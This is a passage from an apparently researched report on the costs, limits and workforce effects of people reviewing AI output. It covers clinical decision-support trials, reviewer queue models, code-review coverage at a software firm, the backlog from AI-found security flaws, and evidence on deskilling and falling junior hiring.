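The students were also new to the task, and court staff might gain less from the assistant because they already know where to look. But the students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist that the court does not normally use, and both probably made the unaided group more accurate than a busy court. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court, which could also show whether people start to rely too much on the assistant.

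### AI that checks clinicians

AI can also check a person's work instead of the other way round. The person still does the whole task, so AI saves no work. It pays only if it prevents enough errors. If AI leads people to correct a share a of their own errors, and dealing with its advice costs v, the expected cost is:

h(1 − a)C + w + v

Ignoring the harm from wrong advice, AI is then worthwhile if h·a·C is greater than v. If an error costs $5,000, preventing 16% of errors saves an average of $8 per task when people make an error in 1% of tasks, and $280 when they make one in 35%.

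Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI in this way. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. As they fill in a patient's record, AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, checks it in the background. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow mark for advice the clinician can ignore, and a red alert the clinician must read before continuing.

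*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians, who did not know which visits had involved AI, rated the records of a random sample of 5,666. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. This amounts to one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. It also implies that about a third of the visits without AI contained a diagnostic error, so even a modest percentage reduction could matter.

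The software alone did little to get clinicians to act on serious alerts. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left these alerts unresolved nearly as often as clinicians for whom it ran without showing its results. Penda then coached its staff and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and they began to act on more alerts. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze the results, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

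The physicians judged only the written records, and a better record doesn't always mean better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. An on-site physician then examined the same patient and rated both plans without knowing which was which.

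The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback was helpful. Academic physicians who saw only the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests did not show better detection of malaria, anaemia or urinary infections.

The LLM made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. On tests and prescriptions, following a recommendation was about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's, so the good and bad advice roughly cancelled out. The physician's plan is not a perfect standard. Also, the health workers would normally have referred 77% of the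 patients to a physician, so the LLM might do better with simpler cases.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of Penda's tool that followed patients and recorded whether treatment failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Expert reviewers again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly.

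The Penda studies therefore provide evidence that AI improved clinicians' records and recorded decisions, but not yet that it made patients healthier. The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so even a small benefit would justify using it.

Reviewers considered 92% of a sample of 1,000 serious alerts in this trial mostly or completely appropriate, so wrong advice was also not the main problem. Clinicians fully followed the advice only 19.5% of the time, and the reviewers thought their decision to follow or disregard it was justified in only 28.4% of cases. A tool can fail to help because people ignore good advice, which appears in the formula as a low value of a.

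Some tools improve decisions but take more of the clinician's time. In simulated consultations run by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors with AI listed the right diagnosis in about one more consultation in every eight, but their consultations took 10.7% longer. The extra time is worthwhile if a missed diagnosis would be serious, but less so if the patient would recover anyway.

### What separates gains from losses

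The court study and METR's first trial differ most clearly in how much effort checking took compared with doing the work. A law student could click a link to see the date of the last payment, which might otherwise have taken a search through dozens of pages. The largest savings came on requirements involving this kind of search. In METR's trial, developers had to judge whether new code would fit into projects averaging more than a million lines, and much of what they needed to know was not written down.

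How well people do without AI also matters. Without AI, the law students made errors on about 12% of requirements and Penda's clinicians made many more, whereas METR's developers were experts who produced good code quickly. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained much more from AI when it was better at the task than they were.

A low baseline isn't enough for AI to help, however. The Nigerian health workers also had plenty of errors to correct, but they received advice of mixed quality and couldn't tell which parts to follow. The same combination made the non-expert in the worked example do worse with AI, although the health workers seem to have had no gain rather than a clear loss.

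The 2026 meta-analysis also found larger gains when people and AI did different parts of a task and when the AI explained its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways. Their 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations.

All of this evidence covers short periods. If people lose skills after years of using AI, they could catch fewer of its errors and also do worse work without it, so the comparison would need new measurements.

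### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Some critics of human review argue that a human reviewer may make the result worse when AI is more accurate than people at a task, and there is good evidence that this happens. In one experiment described in a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When the same researchers asked people to classify pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%.

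Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed in 2024, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were stronger at the task, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

The cost formula leaves out this problem because it assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. If they do so for a share f of the correct outputs, review improves accuracy only when:

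e·d > (1 − e)·f

If 2% of an AI's documents contain errors, an expert who catches 40% of those errors does more harm than good if they introduce errors into more than about 0.8% of the correct documents. For a non-expert who catches 10%, the limit is about 0.2%, or one correct document in 490. These limits fall as the AI's error rate falls.

If the non-expert used the AI's documents without review, each would cost 0.02 × $20,000, or $400. Review lowers this to $375.40 if the non-expert spoils none of the correct documents, but raises it to $473.40 if they spoil 0.5% of them. All three costs are higher than the $300 per document it would cost to work without AI.

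The objection is therefore sound for some tasks, but it isn't an argument for working without AI. In the hotel experiment, people working alone had the worst results. The objection also doesn't apply every time the AI is stronger. The court assistant was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, yet students who used it did better than the assistant alone on six of them. Their average advantage was about one percentage point and not statistically significant, but they did not reduce accuracy. They could check each recommendation against the file, while people judging a hotel review had little to check the AI's answer against.

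Human review can help most when the AI is unreliable on its own. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out social science studies from start to finish. Experts found critical failures in 72% of the studies that the agents completed alone. The rate fell to 16% when people had to approve the research question, the method and the final result, and fixed software handled the data and calculations. A smaller follow-up suggested that the human decisions and the fixed software each helped. The experiment didn't include people working without AI, so it can't show whether AI was worth using.

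Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Suppose an expert reviews 1,000 documents, corrects 8 errors that would have cost $5,000 each, and introduces 10 mistakes that cost $100 each. The review adds two wrong documents overall, so a firm that compared only error counts would remove the reviewer, even though the review prevents $40,000 in losses and causes only $1,000.

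## The load on experts who supervise AI output

The cost formula for a single task assumes that a qualified reviewer is available when the draft arrives. If AI lets a team produce three times as many drafts with the same number of reviewers, either the drafts wait for review or each one gets less attention.

### How a queue grows before capacity runs out

Suppose that, on average, 8 items arrive each day and an expert can review 10. The expert has time to spare, but a queue will still form sometimes, because items arrive irregularly, some take longer than others, and idle time in the morning can't be saved for the afternoon.

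In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, items arrive at random at an average rate of a per day. One reviewer takes them in order and finishes an average of m per day when busy, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Let p(n) be the share of the time when n items are waiting or under review. In the long run, the number rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back, so a × p(n) = m × p(n + 1). Each share is therefore a/m times the one before, which makes the average number of items a / (m − a). Dividing by the arrival rate a gives the mean time from an item's arrival to the end of its review:

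mean time = 1 / (m − a)

For a reviewer who can handle 10 items a day:

| Items arriving per day | Share of time spent reviewing | Average number waiting or under review | Mean time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 days |

Going from 8 items to 9.5 adds only 19% more work, but each item takes four times as long to clear. Several reviewers sharing a queue would clear it faster, but their delays also rise steeply as they approach full capacity.

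The formula no longer applies if more than 10 items arrive per day, because the backlog then keeps growing. With 12 arrivals a day, it grows by 40 items in a month of 20 working days. The reviewer can prevent this by spending less time on each item, but will then catch a smaller share of errors. In Lijo's model of checking, the chance of missing an error after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), so a reviewer who misses 40% of errors would miss about 63% (the square root of 0.4) in half the time. If 2% of documents are wrong, this reviewer would miss 8 errors when checking 1,000 documents, and about 25 when checking 2,000 in the same total time.

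### A software company that doubled its output

Real teams can also let work bypass the review queue. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a business software company that did this. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

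The company approached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44 pull requests each in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025. The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
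| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Almost all of the human review that disappeared was review with comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, which is an assumption of the queue model.

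The number of pull requests without human review grew more than their share did, because the company was also producing more pull requests. For every 100 it used to produce, about 11 had no human review. It now produced about 310, and about 99 of those had no review, nine times as many as before.

The delays also fit the queue model. Before the surge, the slowest 10% of pull requests with a commented human review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The threshold for all pull requests peaked near 66 hours, then fell because more of them skipped this kind of review.

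The findings on quality are evidence against the worry that less review lets more errors through. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly across the company. Developers opened more bug fixes in the same project in the week after an AI-written change, but they also opened more new features by almost the same margin. The extra fixes apparently came from a general rise in activity rather than from more mistakes.

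If commented reviews had been stopping many errors that show up quickly, cutting their coverage almost in half should have led to more reversals. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught those errors, or the human comments had mostly been about other things. Either would be good news for the company. But people can only undo errors they notice, and a fault like the clothing shop's refund error can go unnoticed for months. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undetected defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They reasonably treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though it comes from a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools.

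Vendor data suggest the opposite. Hyrax (2026) cites a Faros AI report on 22,000 developers in which incidents per pull request rose 243% and merges without review rose 31%. These figures are second-hand, and a comparison over time can't show that AI caused the increases. The study by He and colleagues deserves more weight because it compares developers with their own earlier work and tests other explanations. But it doesn't count incidents, so the two sources don't directly contradict each other.

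*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations involved in AI and found that most developers' AI-assisted work still got a human review. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this share held steady. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

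### More code than finished software

When review and other human work can't keep up, extra code may never become a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The effects of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, shrank at each stage of production:

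| Output | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines AI-assisted output from the stage before with human effort. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for missing human effort. If code and effort have equal weight, one stage of such a model looks like this:

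output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If code and effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output to 1.21, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but output has a ceiling with any weights as long as human effort is necessary and fixed.

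The estimate is based on the pattern of output, not on direct observation of reviewers. Developers might also put more changes into each release, or use AI for experiments they never meant to publish. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use of new apps in their first three months. If customer demand is the bottleneck, adding reviewers would not remove it.

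### The backlog in security repairs

Maintainers of open-source software have more experience than most people of checking AI output. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that maintainers once received mostly worthless AI-generated reports of security flaws but now receive high-quality ones. Better reports can increase their work, because they can't dismiss a credible report at a glance.

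Anthropic has used its Claude models to search for such flaws on a large scale, partly through a programme called Project Glasswing. By 2 November 2026, its public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's own count of fixes was higher, at 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this total includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report.

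Even by the higher count, reports are arriving faster than repairs. A message on Openwall (2026), a computer security site, quotes the dashboard's figures from May:

| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Reported but not patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

Over these 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports and released about 3 fixes a day. The share of reports patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a patch tripled. Some reports are wrong, and maintainers may decide that others don't need a fix, so the number without a patch is not a count of dangerous flaws. It also covers 680 projects, some of which may be keeping up.

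Possible flaws also wait for review before the reports go out. Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 of them, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". It has also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without this independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything. This shortens Anthropic's queue by moving the checking to the maintainers.

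VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to decide on nine. Cornelißen adds that an earlier batch of five "confirmed" findings took hours to check and yielded only one minor flaw. Since late October, curl has required low- and medium-severity issues to be reported publicly because of the "avalanche" of reports. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and curl is only one project, so the high rejection rate may not be typical.

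Experts with too many reports to review can sort them by urgency, but this depends on reliable labels. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who read only the findings Claude rated critical or high would still have to read more than nine in ten.

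### Work with no clear end

It is also hard to know when to stop checking. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, points out in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that people generally know when something they are creating is done, or at least good enough. A reviewer doesn't know whether a draft contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Lijo's formula gives a stopping point only because it assumes the reviewer knows the error rate and how long errors take to find. If a draft has a 2% chance of containing an error and errors take five minutes to find on average, the chance is still about 0.3% after ten minutes without finding one, and further checking can't reduce it to zero.

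Once an error is found, someone also has to correct it and check the correction. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake in an AI suggestion when the fix took more effort. Feigh also cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies showing that people remember what they produce far better than what they only read. An expert who approved a contract may therefore know it less well than one who wrote it, which matters when a client asks about a clause months later.

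Checking can also feel unproductive, because an expert may spend an hour on it and find nothing wrong. This makes it harder to stay motivated, which is a separate problem from the lapses of attention that occur when errors are rare.

AI can shift most of the work on a report from the drafter to the reviewer. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (Tate and Yang, 2026) describes a panel discussion with people from industry in New Zealand. The drafter used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but with AI the reviewer does more than 80%. A person with little knowledge of the subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. Some reviewers said they sometimes had to "let it go".

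Tate and Yang report burnout, low job satisfaction and high staff turnover among experts who supervise AI output. Their evidence comes from a panel and the organisations they spoke with, so it shows the problem exists but not how common it is. Scott, in *The Workslop Crisis*, cites a larger survey by Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp. About 40% of US workers said they had received "workslop", AI content that looks professional but lacks substance, and each case took a colleague about two hours to rework. These figures are respondents' own estimates, and both BetterUp and Scott's employer, Workday, sell services to employers.

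He and colleagues offer some harder evidence on working hours. Developers were active on about one more day a month after adopting AI, and activity outside their usual hours rose from 7% to 11% of the total. These figures cover all of their work, not just reviewing, and may overstate the extra hours because each additional pull request leaves another timestamp.

Experts may still like working with AI. Many developers in METR's second experiment held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. But those developers were choosing when to use AI for their own work. A reviewer of other people's AI drafts has to check them without getting the time savings, so the same tool could make one colleague's job more pleasant and another's worse. There seems to be little good evidence on job satisfaction for each group separately.

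### Who answers for an approved error

AI can't take legal responsibility for its output. Tate and Yang explain that the law treats AI systems as property, not persons, so liability falls on people or organisations. The organisation using the AI is usually responsible. The developer or vendor may be liable if the tool was faulty, and a data supplier may share responsibility for wrong or biased data.

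Individual professionals can still be penalised for a mistake, as when the appeals court fined the husband's lawyer in the Georgia divorce case. In other cases, the firm takes the public blame. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, note that Deloitte Australia apologised for AI-generated errors in a A$440,000 report for the federal government. They also found that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it, so an employer may be answering for work that nobody checked.

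Automation can take practical control of a decision while a person remains responsible for it, a problem Feigh traces to the engineer David Woods, who described it in 1985. An expert reviewing an AI draft may have the formal right to reject it but not the time to find a reason to. Colleagues may see an expert who checks each item properly as the bottleneck. Quick approval may draw no complaints until an error causes harm, and the record will then show that the expert approved the work.

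Higher volume increases this exposure even if the AI gets no worse. In the earlier example, doubling the reviewer's workload without giving them more time roughly tripled the number of wrong documents they approved. Feigh argues that people who remain accountable for AI-assisted work must have the time, training and authority to check it. For this reviewer, that authority would include leaving documents in the queue.

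## How AI use affects the supply of people able to check it

Time, training and authority help only if there are experts to use them. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a task removes the practice that keeps its human supervisor skilled. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft, where a computer runs the process and a person watches it and takes over when something goes wrong. A person experienced in running a plant by hand can correct a problem with a few well-timed actions, but after years of only watching may be as clumsy as a beginner. Taking over also calls for more skill than normal, because a process that needs a person is usually behaving strangely.

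Knowledge also becomes harder for people to recall when they seldom use it, and they build it by acting and seeing what happens. The supervisors of the early 1980s had learned to run their plants by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Bainbridge added that the most successful automation may need the most operator training, because it gives people so little practice.

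A lawyer reviewing an AI memo has more time than a pilot and can look things up, so losing quick reactions matters less, but losing practice may still matter. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported that when they used AI, they spent less time reading documentation, stepping through code and talking problems over with colleagues. They also lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported fixing bugs and solving hard problems alone about as often as before. These are the programmers' own impressions, but they suggest that AI mostly changes what programmers practise rather than stopping them from practising.

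AI use could reduce the supply of capable reviewers in three ways. Experts may lose their skills, which researchers call deskilling. Learners may fail to acquire those skills, and employers may offer fewer of the junior jobs in which people learn them.

### Whether experts lose their skills

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors then did some examinations with the AI and some without it, depending on the day. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided examinations from about three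 months after.

In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods and did not randomly choose which doctors would use AI, so anything else that changed between the periods could explain the fall. The workload changed a great deal. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet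 Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths. Osmani also questioned whether a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might only have changed their habits.

The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the overall fall in the rate. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women started from an unusually high rate, so some of their drop may be a return to normal after a lucky period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not change. Budzyń and colleagues later fairly described their study as "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

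A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

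| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after it stopped using the AI. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish doctors' decline could therefore reflect a temporary habit of waiting for the AI's marks. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

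But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a real loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, but doctors may have improved over those years for other reasons. Sánchez searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only the Polish study. The evidence that AI makes experienced professionals lose their skills is therefore still weak, and it comes from software that marks images, not from LLMs that draft whole documents.

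### Whether learners acquire the skills

The evidence that AI can interfere with learning is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to learn with or without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

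Anthropic, which supported the research, reports average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for those without AI. The gap in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, and this difference was not statistically significant.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer of AI code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the reason is that programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. They also watched recordings of the AI group and found that the results varied with how people used the assistant:

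| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
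| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are very small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may just have been more eager to learn. But the fastest approach was also one of the worst for learning, and a firm that rewards junior staff for speed may be encouraging them to use it.

The programmers took the quiz right after the tasks, so it doesn't show what they would have known a month later. The result is somewhat more credible because it goes against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools.

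*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. On one task, students with AI took 5.9 minutes on average, compared with 11.4 for students without it. Right after the session, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others. In a later quiz, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Recalling a line doesn't show that a student understands the program, but a student who remembers nothing of their own code will have trouble explaining or repairing it.

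*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, with nearly 1,000 high school students, that tested whether a different design could prevent the harm. During mathematics practice, one group could use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface, another used a tutor built on the same model with instructions designed to protect learning, and a third had no AI.

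| Type of help | Grades during practice, compared with no AI | Grades after losing access, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | Harm largely avoided |

The 17% is a relative fall, so a student who would have scored 60 without using AI would score about 50. Bastani and colleagues report that students with the ordinary chat used it as a "crutch". A teacher who saw only their practice grades would have thought they were learning more than their classmates, when they were learning less. Even students with the guided tutor, who did much better than their classmates in practice, did not have a similar advantage later. Good work done with AI is therefore poor evidence that a trainee could do or check that work alone.

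Some evidence from real work is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors, some of whom had trained with AI that marks possible growths. Those trained with AI did better on measures of quality. With only six doctors, differences in talent could explain the result, but it suggests that beginners can keep some of what they learn with AI.

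The evidence from the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial is weaker. They found more polyps after using AI than before, but the gain almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Shen and Tamkin also cite two studies in which office workers and consultants did better with AI but lost the advantage when they worked without it.

Teachers can also use AI's mistakes to train people to check its work. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students repaired AI-generated code with deliberate bugs. They said this gave them practice reading, tracing and fixing plausible programs, and one said it was useful to see bugs other than "the ones you are always making yourself". These are the students' own opinions, so they don't show whether the students became better at finding errors.

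### Whether junior jobs are disappearing

People can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), which is the gap the paper reports.

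The study found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. The gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the results by the same researchers, distinguishes between knowledge people can learn from textbooks and knowledge they gain through practice and mentoring. Employment fell for young workers in occupations that rely heavily on textbook knowledge, and rose for experienced workers in occupations that rely more on knowledge gained through practice. If AI is the cause, this would be the generational problem that Bainbridge described, because employers want experienced people who can supervise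 AI but are offering fewer of the jobs in which people gain that experience.

But AI may not be the main cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Two other findings are more consistent with AI as a cause. The gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

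Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that studies using other data and methods have found a range of results. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says other researchers have found lower hiring of young people in AI-exposed jobs in the US and the UK.

Youth employment grew in occupations less exposed to AI, so a general slump in youth hiring can't explain the gap in the payroll data. The evidence indicates that junior hiring fell in exposed US occupations, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause.

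The exposed occupations include customer service as well as software development. Losing customer service jobs would do little to reduce the number of future auditors or senior engineers, so the 19% gap doesn't imply a 19% fall in future experts.

### How slowly a shortage appears

Even a large fall in the number of people entering a profession has little effect at first. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, 4% of them leave each year, and 40 new ones qualify. The numbers balance, so the stock stays at 1,000. If only 32 people qualify each year from now on, the stock will fall until 4% of it equals 32, which happens at 800. After t years it will be:

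experts = 800 + 200 × 0.96^t

The number of new experts per year drops by 20% at once, but the stock falls by only 0.8% in the first year, from 1,000 to 992. It takes about 17 years to fall to 900, halfway to 800. The last column of the table shows what happens if the profession notices the problem after ten years and goes back to 40 qualifiers a year.

| Years from now | 32 qualify every year | 32 a year for ten years, then 40 |
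|---|---|---|
| 5 | 963 | 963 |
| 10 | 933 | 933 |
| 20 | 888 | 955 |
| 40 | 839 | 980 |

The profession recovers as slowly as it declines. Thirty years after returning to its old intake, it would still be 20 experts short. Training further delays both decline and recovery, since a trainee hired today may need years to qualify.

These numbers are illustrative, and the rate of decline depends on when people leave. If everyone worked for exactly 25 years, the number of people able to check the work would fall by 8 a year, to 920 after ten years and 800 after 25.

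A head count also does not capture any loss of skill. After ten years, about 665 of the 933 experts would be from the original group and 268 would have qualified since. If the newer experts had learned less and could each do only three-quarters as much good checking, the profession could do as much as about 866 of the original experts. The loss would be twice that in the head count.

Over a few years, the shortage of experts matters much less than the growth in work to review. With 933 experts, each would have about 7% more work if the total stayed the same, while the load per reviewer doubled in less than a year at the software company that He and colleagues studied. The shortage develops more slowly, but hiring more people can't solve it quickly.

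### Whether better AI could replace the missing experts

One counterargument is that better AI will need fewer human reviewers. If 1,000 experts are needed now and the need falls by 20% before the number of experts does, 800 will be enough. This is somewhat plausible because AI is improving much faster than experts are retiring. Bainbridge's paper also partly supports the counterargument. If an organisation uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for a task, the person monitoring it has no sound basis for rejecting its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and assigning more people to it would not help.

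The reply holds only if AI with less review would let through no more serious errors than AI and experts together do now, and someone would have to show this for each kind of work. By the rule of three, ruling out a serious-error rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without such an error, assuming the experts checking them would notice every one. An expert who can check 20 cases a day would need 150 working days, and a new model or a different kind of case could require another sample. This testing might take fewer experts than routine review, but they would need to be very good, because the errors that remain in better systems tend to be harder to notice.

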